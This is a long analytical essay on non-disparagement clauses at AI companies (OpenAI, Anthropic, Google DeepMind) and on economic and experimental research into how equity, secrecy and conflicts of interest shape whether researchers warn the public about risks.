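Within weeks, people claimed online that Anthropic had also asked some departing staff for secret promises not to criticize it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said that Anthropic had never tied such promises to vested equity, but that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them in June. The same month, current and former staff of several AI companies published the Right to Warn letter, which asked employers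 to give up such terms where they stopped people raising concerns about risk.

Employees who refused to sign OpenAI's release risked losing equity they had already earned, whereas people who turn down severance pay give up only extra money, probably a much smaller sum. This difference matters less to the public, because a former employee who promises silence in exchange for severance is just as quiet as one who does so to keep their equity. If the promise is also secret, outsiders cannot tell that it was made.

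McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce the promise against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. This commitment is narrower than OpenAI's release of its former staff, because it only limits when Anthropic will enforce the term. People who signed still have to judge whether a criticism counts as a safety concern, and a complaint about how management treats researchers, for example, might or might not. Anthropic's agreements have not become public as OpenAI's did, so this account of them relies largely on what Anthropic has said.

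### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 a similar term became public at Google DeepMind, where London staff had signed it as part of their employment. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, resigned after three years and gave the BBC an interview, published on 21 October. She objected to Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries and said that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported. She decided to ignore the restriction because she thought the public should know what the company was doing, according to Glavcom's Ukrainian report *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*.

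On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. In September, while still at the company, Kirsch had made a formal protected disclosure objecting to the clause, but he said nothing changed.

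Both had concerns about a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little ability to see what they were, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. He also said current models are "not robust enough" for such work (quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). These are safety warnings from people who had worked on the technology, but they concern how a customer might use the models, not the chance that AI escapes human control. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its own AI principles, and that staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and are protected from retaliation.

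The clause did not stop Liguori or Kirsch. It may also have had little effect on many of their colleagues until that week, because they had forgotten it or never noticed it. One employee told The Washington Post that Liguori's interview prompted UK staff to look at their own contracts, and that some of them found the same term there. Once they knew about the clause, it could start to deter them, so the publicity that turned staff against it may also have made it more effective, at least for a while.

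Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Post reviewed a contract in which the ban continued after employment and had no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the dispute. The Post also interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation by the company. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes one of them as saying that disclosures by staff are often the only way the public learns of actual and potential harms.

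On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, so that the ban on disparagement applies only while they work there. Existing contracts did not change, and Google did not say whether it would amend them.

The employees wanted the clause deleted from those contracts as well. Spider's Web notes that a term stays in the contract even if the employer says it does not intend to use it. Management can change its mind, so a former employee has to trust the assurance for the rest of their life. Google's assurance also covered only former employees, not current researchers. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable at all (UK whistleblower law overrides it for protected disclosures) but still expected it to intimidate colleagues.

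The Polish account also makes a fair counterpoint, that employees who criticize their employer can be wrong about the risk or unaware of part of the picture, and may simply dislike a lawful business decision. Lifting a ban on criticism lets the public hear more from insiders, including some mistaken claims. Checking those claims is a better response than a lifetime ban, which also blocks accurate warnings.

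None of the published accounts mentions a threat to equity at Google. Such a threat would also be harder to carry out there because, as Vox explains, Google's employees receive ordinary listed shares, which they can sell on the stock market. Liguori described a different fear, and IBTimes UK quotes her as saying that people at the company were scared of retaliation and damage to their careers.

### The terms compared

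| | OpenAI's exit release (2024 version) | Anthropic's agreements, as the company described them | Google DeepMind's UK clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving, although the equity agreement already required a release | On leaving with severance pay, or on joining in some countries outside the US | During employment; Kirsch signed in 2024 |
| Duration of the ban on criticism | No end date | Not public | No end date |
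| Penalty | Loss of vested units, damages and legal fees; in one case, exclusion from tender offers for not signing | Not public, but no loss of vested equity | No threat to equity reported; Liguori described fear of retaliation and harm to careers |
| Secrecy of the term | Secret except from advisers and immediate family | Unclear in some agreements; signers may now disclose it | No secrecy reported; Kirsch published the clause |
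| Exceptions for protected disclosures | Reports to government agencies, and rights that a contract cannot remove | Not public | None, according to Kirsch |
| Status | Withdrawn in May 2024, except where the promise was mutual | In removal since June 2024; the company promised not to enforce it against safety concerns | In force in existing contracts as of early November 2026; the company promised not to enforce it against leavers |

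OpenAI's terms were the harshest of the three, mainly because they combined a very large penalty with secrecy. But OpenAI's release had better exceptions than Google's clause as Kirsch described it, because it explicitly allowed signers to go to government agencies. The legal effect may be similar, since the law protects some disclosures whatever a contract contains, but employees who read only their contracts would have very different ideas of what they may do.

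### Who stayed silent

The documents show what the companies forbade, but not which researchers held something back because of a clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon after the Vox reports, estimated that OpenAI's terms had kept hundreds of former employees from criticizing the company. That estimate counts people bound by the terms, some of whom may have had no complaint.

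OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 could have distinguished the two groups, since former employees who wanted to criticize the company could now do so. According to the same post, however, few had publicly confirmed being released. Some may not have received the memo, or may have had a mutual clause that still bound them. Others may have wanted to stay eligible for tender offers, or may have had no wish to criticize the company and so saw no point in announcing that they could. Confidentiality terms also still covered the most useful information they could have revealed.

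The post borrowed the idea of a warrant canary from internet companies, which can receive secret government orders to hand over customers' data. Some of these companies published a statement that they had never received such an order. If one came, they could take the statement down without breaking the rule against mentioning the order. Former OpenAI employees could similarly state that no agreement stops them from criticizing the company. The more of them who did so, the more the silence of the others would suggest that they were still under a ban. Silence would still be weak evidence about any one person, because someone who is free to speak may never get round to saying so.

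## Economic theory: when a researcher publishes, warns or stays silent

Outsiders can learn from a former employee's silence only if they know roughly what that person stood to gain or lose by speaking. Economists have long studied a similar choice, whether scientists publish a discovery or keep it private. Their work helps explain why university scientists usually publish and why companies often have to pay scientists extra for secrecy. It fits warnings about danger less well, because warnings mostly don't earn the rewards that publishing a discovery does.

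### Why priority credit makes disclosure pay

A university cannot easily tell how hard its scientists work. If it paid for effort, a scientist who did very little could claim that the problem was too hard. But it can check a published discovery, so it rewards success instead. Priority credit, which goes only to whoever publishes first, is central to Dasgupta and David (1994), *Toward a new economics of science*, whose ideas Barba Navaretti and colleagues restate. The winner gets nearly all the credit because a runner-up could have copied the published answer and claimed to have found it independently.

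A scientist paid only for being first to make a discovery would earn nothing after losing the race, so universities also pay a fixed salary, often for teaching. AI companies instead add equity to the salary, and the equity pays out whether or not anyone publishes.

Even in open science, credit for publishing first is a weak incentive to warn. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that scientists hold back partial results in case a rival uses them to reach the more important result first. An early sign of danger is usually a partial result. Credit also depends on success that others can verify, and a warning about a future accident is hard to verify because, if people heed it and no accident happens, nobody can be sure that one would have.

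Credit may also encourage scientists to test unpopular ideas. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of pure truth-seekers might do worse than one whose members had "baser motives". In his example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so every rational chemist uses X-rays and nobody tries the models, although they might have worked.

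In one version of the example, a method's chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of people using the method, p is the highest chance it can reach, and k measures how quickly the chance rises toward p as more people join. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. If all the chemists use X-rays, the chance that someone finds the structure is 52%. The best split, with 13 chemists on X-rays and seven on models, raises it to 59%.

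Suppose each chemist wants the credit, and everyone using a method is equally likely to be the one who succeeds with it. The first chemist to switch to models would raise their chance of winning from 2.6% to 2.9%. A second would also gain by switching, but a third would not. With two people on models, the community's chance of success is 56%, which is higher than if everyone had followed the evidence but lower than with the best split. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, an online summary of Kitcher's argument, describes the same effect, that people who seek credit study neglected but plausible hypotheses more often than people who seek only truth.

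By this reasoning, a university researcher who doubts a popular safety method has a selfish reason to test it, since few others are competing for the credit. Equity gives no such reward, because it pays every shareholder at the same rate no matter who makes the discovery. A company can assign people to look for flaws, and a good manager might divide researchers between the two tasks in the best way. But the manager also chooses the goal and decides whether to share the flaws they find with outsiders.

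Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody has it. That assumption is reasonable for the structure of a molecule but much less so for a claim that a future AI system will cause a catastrophe, so credit for such claims may go to whoever is most persuasive.

### What changes when a company employs the researcher

Universities and companies also differ in who controls the research. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models university scientists as free to choose what they work on, while a company's owner can direct its scientists towards whatever will make money. In the model, scientists like to choose for themselves, so a company has to pay them more than a university does.

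In this model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product. Suppose a university scientist earns $100,000 a year and would choose to work towards the product 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, being required to do that work would be as unpleasant as losing $500,000. A company that can require it must therefore pay an extra $100,000 (20% of $500,000), for a total salary of $200,000.

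If a year of work towards the product is worth $300,000, the university gets 80% of that value for $100,000, a net gain of $140,000. The company gets all of the value for $200,000, a net gain of $100,000. If the work is worth $1 million, the company gains $800,000 and the university $700,000. Research far from a product is worth less because many later stages could still fail, so research belongs in universities at first and in companies once it is close to a product.

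Aghion and colleagues also consider companies that give scientists some freedom, such as 3M and Google, which have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. A manager who doesn't understand a project well enough to direct it has to leave the scientist alone. As the payoff gets closer, the manager has more reason to learn about the project and take control. So the scientist's freedom should shrink, and pay should rise to compensate. If the model applies to AI companies, researchers there should have lost some freedom as AI products began to make money.

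The model concerns the choice of projects more than disclosure, and it assumes that universities publish their results and that a company can buy an idea along with a promise not to publish it. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) deals directly with the conflict between scientists who want to publish and a company that may lose a competitive advantage if they do. A paper about a dangerous flaw could also alarm customers and regulators. A company might therefore allow a paper on a harmless technical advance and block an equally good one on a flaw, even if neither would help its competitors.

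### How much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish

If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay from employers that allow it. A simple comparison of salaries could hide this, because those employers may also hire better scientists, who can earn more. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern 1999; journal version 2004) addressed this by comparing different job offers to the same person.

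Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates who were looking for research jobs. Of these, 66 had more than one research offer, and his salary analysis used 123 of their 166 offers. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less, although salaries were about the same when he ignored who had received each offer. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000, so biologists gave up roughly $15,000 a year for the freedom to publish.

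Over 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on the few that did not, about a dozen at most. Those jobs may have paid more for a reason the survey didn't cover, such as duller work. The pay gap stayed about the same when Stern controlled for stock options, bonuses, promotion prospects and the type of employer. It was smaller, and only marginally significant, when he excluded academic jobs, which are the least relevant to a researcher choosing between companies.

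An average can also hide large differences between scientists. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept various company jobs, some of which restricted publishing. According to the abstract, some were willing to give up publishing without extra pay. People who wanted publications mainly to help their careers asked for less compensation than people who wanted to advance knowledge. More able scientists asked for more. The jobs were hypothetical, so the answers may not match what people would do with a real offer.

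A company that wants secrecy can therefore get it cheaply by hiring scientists who care little about publishing, though it may have to accept less able ones. If AI companies hire this way, some of their staff are silent because they had little interest in publishing when they took the job. However, both studies concern biologists, and neither measured how much salary people would give up for the freedom to criticise their employer. Publishing in a good journal helps a scientist find the next job, but publicly criticising the last employer may make that harder.

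### The choice to warn

A researcher deciding whether to give a public warning has to weigh its benefits against its costs. On a simple account, the researcher warns if:

credit + conscience + public good > lost equity value + expected forfeiture + legal risk + career harm

A warning's benefit to the public counts only as far as the researcher cares about other people, and only if the warning is likely to change something that nobody else's warning would. Many of these items have no market price, but the two that involve equity are easier to compare.

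Suppose a researcher holds $5 million of vested equity and is considering a warning that would cut the company's valuation by 0.1%. The lower valuation would cost the researcher $5,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the company will respond by cancelling all of the researcher's equity, the expected loss from cancellation is $500,000, a hundred times as much.

The size of the holding makes no difference to this comparison. Someone with $50,000 of equity would expect to lose $50 from the fall in price and $5,000 from forfeiture, which is the same ratio. Forfeiture is the larger expected loss whenever the chance of losing everything is greater than the percentage fall in price. In this example, even a one-in-500 chance would be enough. A threat like the one in OpenAI's former exit terms could therefore deter people even if they thought the company would almost certainly never carry it out.

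A one-in-ten chance of losing all $5 million of their equity probably deters a researcher more than the expected loss of $500,000 implies. A person whose savings are mostly in that equity might much prefer to lose $500,000 for certain. Legal costs add to the risk.

A warning that cut the valuation by 10% would also cost this researcher $500,000 through the share price alone. A few findings might be that serious, but for most warnings one researcher's share of the loss would be small, so the effect on the value of their equity would give them little direct reason to stay quiet.

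The same equity could still affect what the researcher believes. The decision whether to speak depends only on how much speaking would change the equity's price, but the whole $5 million depends on whether the company's main product is safe. It is therefore much more comfortable to believe that the product is safe, and a researcher who settles on that belief never gets as far as deciding whether to warn.

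Equity can give a researcher a reason to raise a problem inside the company. If a flaw is likely to cause an expensive accident, shareholders gain when the company fixes it first, and they gain most if the fix works and the public never hears about the flaw. A large stake could therefore make a researcher more willing to report a danger to managers and less willing to report it to a journalist.

Other employees lose money too when a warning lowers the share price. If a company's staff hold $100 billion of equity, a 0.1% fall costs them $100 million. They might resent the person who spoke, and some of them may later be asked for a reference or be hiring at another company. The researcher might therefore lose only a little on their own shares but suffer much greater harm to their career. An anonymous warning would avoid some of this, but the researcher would get no credit for it, and outsiders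 would find it harder to judge whether to believe it.

### What outsiders can learn from silence

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. If there is one, each departing employee will criticise the company with probability 0.6. If there isn't, each will criticise it with probability 0.1, because some people leave with other complaints or are mistaken. The outsider then sees five people leave without saying anything.

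If there is a hidden problem, the probability that all five stay silent is 0.4 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.010. If there is no problem, it is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.59. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these numbers with the starting chance:

0.30 × 0.010 / (0.30 × 0.010 + 0.70 × 0.59) ≈ 0.007

The outsider can now be fairly confident that the company is not hiding a serious problem. But suppose all five had signed a non-disparagement clause that made criticism ten times less likely, lowering its probability to 0.06 if the company is hiding a serious problem and 0.01 if it is not. Silence is then likely in both cases, and the same five departures lower the chance of a hidden problem only from 0.30 to 0.25. It would take 78 silent departures under the clause to reassure the outsider as much as five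 without it.

An outsider who didn't know about the clause would arrive at 0.007 when the right answer was 0.25. A secret clause therefore damages public knowledge more than one that everybody knows about. A company with nothing to hide also has a reason to leave its former staff free to speak, because their silence then counts in its favour. A company that imposes the clause openly loses most of that benefit, but one that does so secretly can keep the benefit until somebody finds out.

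The clause might deter people with a minor complaint more than people who believe that lives are at risk. If it cut the probability of criticism only to 0.3 when there is a problem, but to 0.01 when there isn't, five silent departures would lower the chance of a problem from 0.30 to 0.07. One person's criticism would raise it to 0.93, compared with 0.72 without the clause, because hardly anyone would take the risk over a minor grievance.

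All these calculations assume that the five people decide independently, which is often unrealistic. They may have worked on the same team, hired the same lawyer or agreed on what to do. If all five always act together, their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's, and without the clause the chance of a problem falls only to 0.16.

In a less extreme case, there is a one-in-five chance that a shared reason, such as a secret clause or a tender offer that nobody wants to be excluded from, keeps everyone silent whatever the truth about the company. Otherwise, people decide independently, as before. The table gives the chance of a serious hidden problem after different numbers of silent departures.

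| Silent departures | Free to speak, deciding independently | Bound by the clause, deciding independently | Apparently free, with a one-in-five chance of a shared reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | Below 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 20 | Below 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

In the last column, silence is reassuring at first and then becomes suspicious. Even at a company with no hidden problem, a tenth of departing employees should find something to criticise. If 20 people leave and none criticises the company, the most likely explanation is that something is keeping them all quiet, so the outsider learns little about it from their silence. A few public complaints from former staff can therefore be a healthy sign, because they show that people can complain.

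Insiders may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each person who knows about a danger sees a benefit in a public warning four times as large as the harm they would suffer by giving it, but would rather someone else gave it. If they can't coordinate, and each settles on the same probability of speaking, the chance that nobody warns rises from about 6% when two people know to 21% when ten do.

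The probabilities in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI company. An employee who knows nothing about safety testing would be silent in either case, so an accountant's departure should hardly count as evidence. People who leave may also be unusually worried, which would make their silence more reassuring if they were really free to speak.

### The case for secrecy

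One good reason for a company to keep some things secret is that research costs money. If competitors could copy every result immediately, a company would have less reason to pay for the work. Barba Navaretti and colleagues accept that a monopoly on knowledge is wasteful, because other people could use the knowledge at no extra cost. But they argue that the prospect of monopoly profits can justify the waste by motivating researchers to do the work. An AI company could reasonably use this argument to defend keeping a training method unpublished.

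Some details are also dangerous to publish. A researcher who finds a reliable way to make a model give instructions for building a weapon should not post the method online while the model is in use. Even a vague statement about the weakness might help attackers find it. Secrecy can protect the public as well as the company, though the company may be tempted to call embarrassing details dangerous.

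Candid debate inside the company also needs some protection. An engineer is more likely to write "I think this release is a mistake" in a memo if they don't expect the memo to appear in a newspaper the next week. Staff who expect their words to leak may soften them or stop writing them down, and managers would then hear fewer warnings.

All three reasons support a confidentiality clause much more strongly than a ban on criticism. A former employee who says that a company's published tests are too weak gives competitors no training method and attackers no instructions. The criticism may well reduce the company's profits if it convinces customers. But the argument for monopoly profits is that they reward a company for producing useful knowledge, which is no reason to protect profits that depend on customers not hearing about a weakness.

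The need for candid debate comes closest to justifying a wider ban. Colleagues may speak less freely around someone who might later attack them in public, even if that person never quotes them. A narrow promise not to reveal internal conversations or personally attack colleagues would solve most of this problem. It wouldn't need to cover the company's products or conduct, and a company could waive it for people reporting serious danger.

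A ban on criticism may well be fair to the company and the employee if the employee had a free choice and received something new in return. A company could argue that such a ban is an ordinary bargain, in which the employee accepts severance pay and both sides prefer the deal to a public quarrel. But the price depends on what silence is worth to the company and what speaking is worth to the employee. Members of the public who might have been warned have no part in the negotiation, so the two sides can agree on silence even when it harms everyone else far more than it benefits either of them.

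## Laboratory experiments: what a financial stake does to judgement

Laboratory experiments test most directly whether a financial stake changes what people believe or only what they say. In most of them, people with a reason to favour one side come to hold beliefs more favourable to it. It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the money.

### Telling a changed belief from a convenient statement

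Suppose 200 people read the same test results for a new product. An experimenter picks 100 of them at random and promises each $20 if the product goes on sale. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike in other ways, such as caution or technical knowledge, so a large difference in how they judge the results probably comes from the promise.

Suppose the people with the promise tell a review panel that the chance of a fault is 10%, while the others say 30%. The first group may be saying whatever gets the product approved. So the experimenter also asks everyone for a private estimate, which the panel will never see, and pays more for accurate ones. Anyone who thinks the chance is 30% loses money, on average, by answering 10%. If the first group's private estimate is 30%, the promise changed only what they said. If it is 20%, the promise also changed what they believed, and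 about half of the 20-point gap reflected a real difference in belief.

Experimenters can also vary when people learn about their stake. If people learn about it after reading the evidence, it can still affect what they say, but it is less likely to affect how they interpret the evidence.

### Taking a side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people acted out a lawsuit over a road accident. They were randomly assigned to be plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file, and predicted what a real judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were far apart found it harder to settle. When people learned their role only after reading the file, the gap shrank and more pairs settled. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias in predictions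 comes from selective evaluation of information, so people seem to give more weight to facts that help their side as they read.

The bias can be expensive for the people who have it. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran a bargaining game in which both sides lost money to a strike until they agreed. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome leaned further in their own favour. This suggests the opinions were sincere, because people using them only as a bargaining tactic should have dropped them once they became costly.

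Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the problem. Stark and Milyavsky write that earlier studies found both lawyers and law students prone to it on average. In their own experiment, they assigned 468 students from twelve US law schools to act for one side of an injury case.

An employee's position is closer to an adviser's than a litigant's, and *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested advisers. In the experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller, each with an agent to advise them, and all four read the same information. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within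 $3 million of that figure.

The sellers' agents privately valued E-Settle at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The $7.8 million gap is more than half the professors' valuation. The agents also had little idea how biased they were. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

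Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed $9. Others got $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the final price favoured their side, and a third group got $3 plus whatever the buyer or seller chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. Agents on the fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their side, yet their private valuations were biased too. Pay made no significant difference to the bias, and Moore and colleagues concluded that being accountable to someone who wanted a particular answer mattered more than money.

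This result counts against the view that equity is the main source of bias at AI companies, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among two roles and three pay schemes, or about nine in each combination. Based on the spread of the valuations, the margin of error on the difference in bias between two pay schemes is roughly $8 million, so the experiment could have missed an effect even if one scheme had doubled the average bias.

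The finding about the fixed fee is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on comparing small groups by pay. It implies that researchers with no equity may also be biased simply because they work for the company. Comparing staff who have a lot of equity with staff who have little would then miss part of the bias, since both groups have the same employer.

In another experiment with 112 people, all the agents received a fixed fee, and their private valuations again differed by role ($16.5 million and $11.3 million). Spending a few minutes getting to know the buyer or seller made no significant difference. The agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. More than half took the bet, but only a quarter of the valuations were that close.

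Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five made-up cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. They had nothing to gain from a convenient answer, because no fee was at risk and there was no real client to please.

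The auditors may also have been stricter than usual, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction. But the difference of eight percentage points is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.037). If the role had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

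### When the bonus stops

Uri Gneezy, a behavioural economist, and his co-authors studied advisers who earned a commission for recommending one of two investments. Some advisers evaluated the investments before learning which one paid the commission, and others evaluated them afterwards. Both groups knew which one paid by the time they gave their advice, so they had the same reason to lie. The advisers who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that paid them. Their extra bias probably came from how they had evaluated the investments, much as the plaintiffs and defendants seem to have read the same case file differently.

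A bonus can also affect advice after it has ended. In *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, Chen and Gesche (2016) asked advisers to recommend one of three gambles to a client who knew less about them. Some advisers were offered a small bonus for recommending Option A, which was so risky that few people would want it. All the advisers then chose a gamble for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for either decision.

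| Decision | Advisers offered the bonus at first | Advisers never offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended A to the first client | More than half | Almost none |
| Chose A for themselves | Almost three times as many as in the other group | Slightly under 10% |
| Recommended A to the second client | 30% | Almost none |

The advisers' choices for themselves are the best evidence of what they believed, because a bad choice cost them their own money. A little over a quarter of the advisers offered the bonus chose A for themselves, about 17 percentage points more than in the other group. Since more than half of them had recommended A to a client, perhaps a third or fewer of those who recommended it had come to prefer it. Most of the others probably recommended it only for the bonus.

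Chen and Gesche attribute the lasting effect to people's wish to think well of themselves. An adviser who recommends A for a bonus and then avoids it when there is no bonus has to admit to being corruptible. Deciding that A was a good choice all along is more comfortable. Some advisers may only have wanted to look consistent to the experimenter, which would not require a change of belief.

If the same thing happens at AI companies, selling shares may not restore a researcher's judgement. Someone who has spent years telling customers that a model is safe would still have a reason to stand by those statements. A study comparing researchers' views before and after they sold their equity could therefore find no change, even if the equity had biased them.

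### Believing something in order to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because sincere confidence is more convincing than faked confidence. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this with 288 people who took an intelligence test. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. Before the persuasion began, everyone privately estimated the chance that they were among the top two in their group of four.

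To get honest estimates, the experimenters asked people to compare winning a prize by being in the top two with winning the same prize through a lottery with known odds. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of being in the top two should prefer a lottery with a 70% chance and refuse one with a 50% chance. The point where they switch reveals their belief, and misreporting it can only lower their chance of winning.

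People who expected to persuade others put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so both groups were overconfident, but the prospect of €15 increased the overconfidence. Leaving out one unusually pessimistic person made this difference statistically insignificant. Schwardmann and van der Weele then repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, with much stronger statistical support.

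They also found that confidence made participants more persuasive. Before the interviews, each participant received a hint about their result that was right three times out of four. A wrong hint made people more or less confident for reasons unrelated to their ability or personality. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of the person's chances by about 0.3 points. At that rate, the 4.2 points of extra confidence in the first experiment would raise an interviewer's estimate by only about 1.3 points.

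Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a separate experiment. People who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate how well they had done, and their extra confidence made them more persuasive. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news.

At an AI company, this kind of bias would probably be strongest among people who recruit staff, raise money or testify to legislators, because they gain the most from sounding sure. A researcher who only runs tests and reports to a manager has less need to convince anyone, but faces the same pressure if they also have to persuade the manager that a model is ready.

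### Why ambiguity matters

A person can't easily believe something that the evidence plainly contradicts. Moore and colleagues chose accounting problems with no clear answer, and participants in the lawsuit experiments had to guess how a judge would weigh conflicting facts. In both cases, a biased answer could seem reasonable to the person giving it.

Suppose an AI model succeeds at 34 of 100 tests of its ability to break into computer systems. A researcher with equity cannot sincerely report a score of 20, but still has to judge whether the tests resemble real attacks, whether a determined criminal would get better results with the model, and whether 34 is dangerous. Forecasting the chance that a future model escapes human control requires many more such judgements, and no one can check the forecast against a known answer.

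Precise measurement therefore limits bias without removing it. The participants studied by Soldà and colleagues did not need to misread their feedback, because they could influence which feedback they got. Similarly, a team could run many tests that its model is likely to pass and few that it is likely to fail, and still report every score accurately. Choosing the tests and the score that counts as dangerous before anyone knows the results would help, but people with a stake might still make those choices.

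Ambiguity also makes dishonesty harder to detect. An adviser who knows only that a jar contains between $10 and $30 in coins might sincerely estimate $28, but the same estimate would be a lie if the adviser knew that the amount was between $19 and $21. Outsiders have similar difficulty detecting a biased researcher, because a wide range of estimates of AI risk can be defended.

### Telling the audience about the stake

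People often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. A researcher might begin a talk on AI safety by saying, "I own shares in the company that made this model." Listeners can then decide how much to trust what follows.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In their experiments, advisers helped other people guess values such as the amount of money in a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, their advice became more biased. Listeners trusted the advice less, but on average they did not correct for the bias enough.

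In an invented example, a jar contains $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, and the listener subtracts $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28, and the listener subtracts $3 and guesses $25. Disclosure made the listener more sceptical, but the guess still got worse because the adviser's exaggeration grew by $4 and the listener's correction grew by only $2.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel less obliged to be fair once they have given a warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. The researchers still think disclosure can do more good than harm if the audience can understand it and nobody treats it as a substitute for removing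 the conflict.

Listeners have trouble correcting for bias even when they try. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, cite earlier research in which advice influenced people who knew it was random. They also describe experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest pressured listeners to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when listeners could decide away from the adviser. A reader at home should therefore feel less of it than a legislator talking to a company researcher in person.

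Other experiments have found that disclosure helps under some conditions. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped when advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value within a very narrow range, so advice outside it was obviously a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically punished bad advice whenever a listener chose to use sanctions, even if the listener couldn't tell it was bad. Cain and Banker argue that disclosure may deter deliberate lying in such conditions but do little to reduce bias in advice that people sincerely believe.

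Cain is defending his own earlier work here, so his criticism of the other studies deserves some caution. But his point about detection fits AI risk well, because even if a researcher's forecast turned out wrong, listeners could rarely tell bias from an honest mistake. Koch and Schmidt's setting would be a better guide to claims people can check quickly, such as a prediction of next month's test score.

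Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2020) again used jars of coins, to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They too found that mandatory disclosure could make the problem worse, and that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The public can't choose between competing advisers in the same way when only one company's staff have tested a model.

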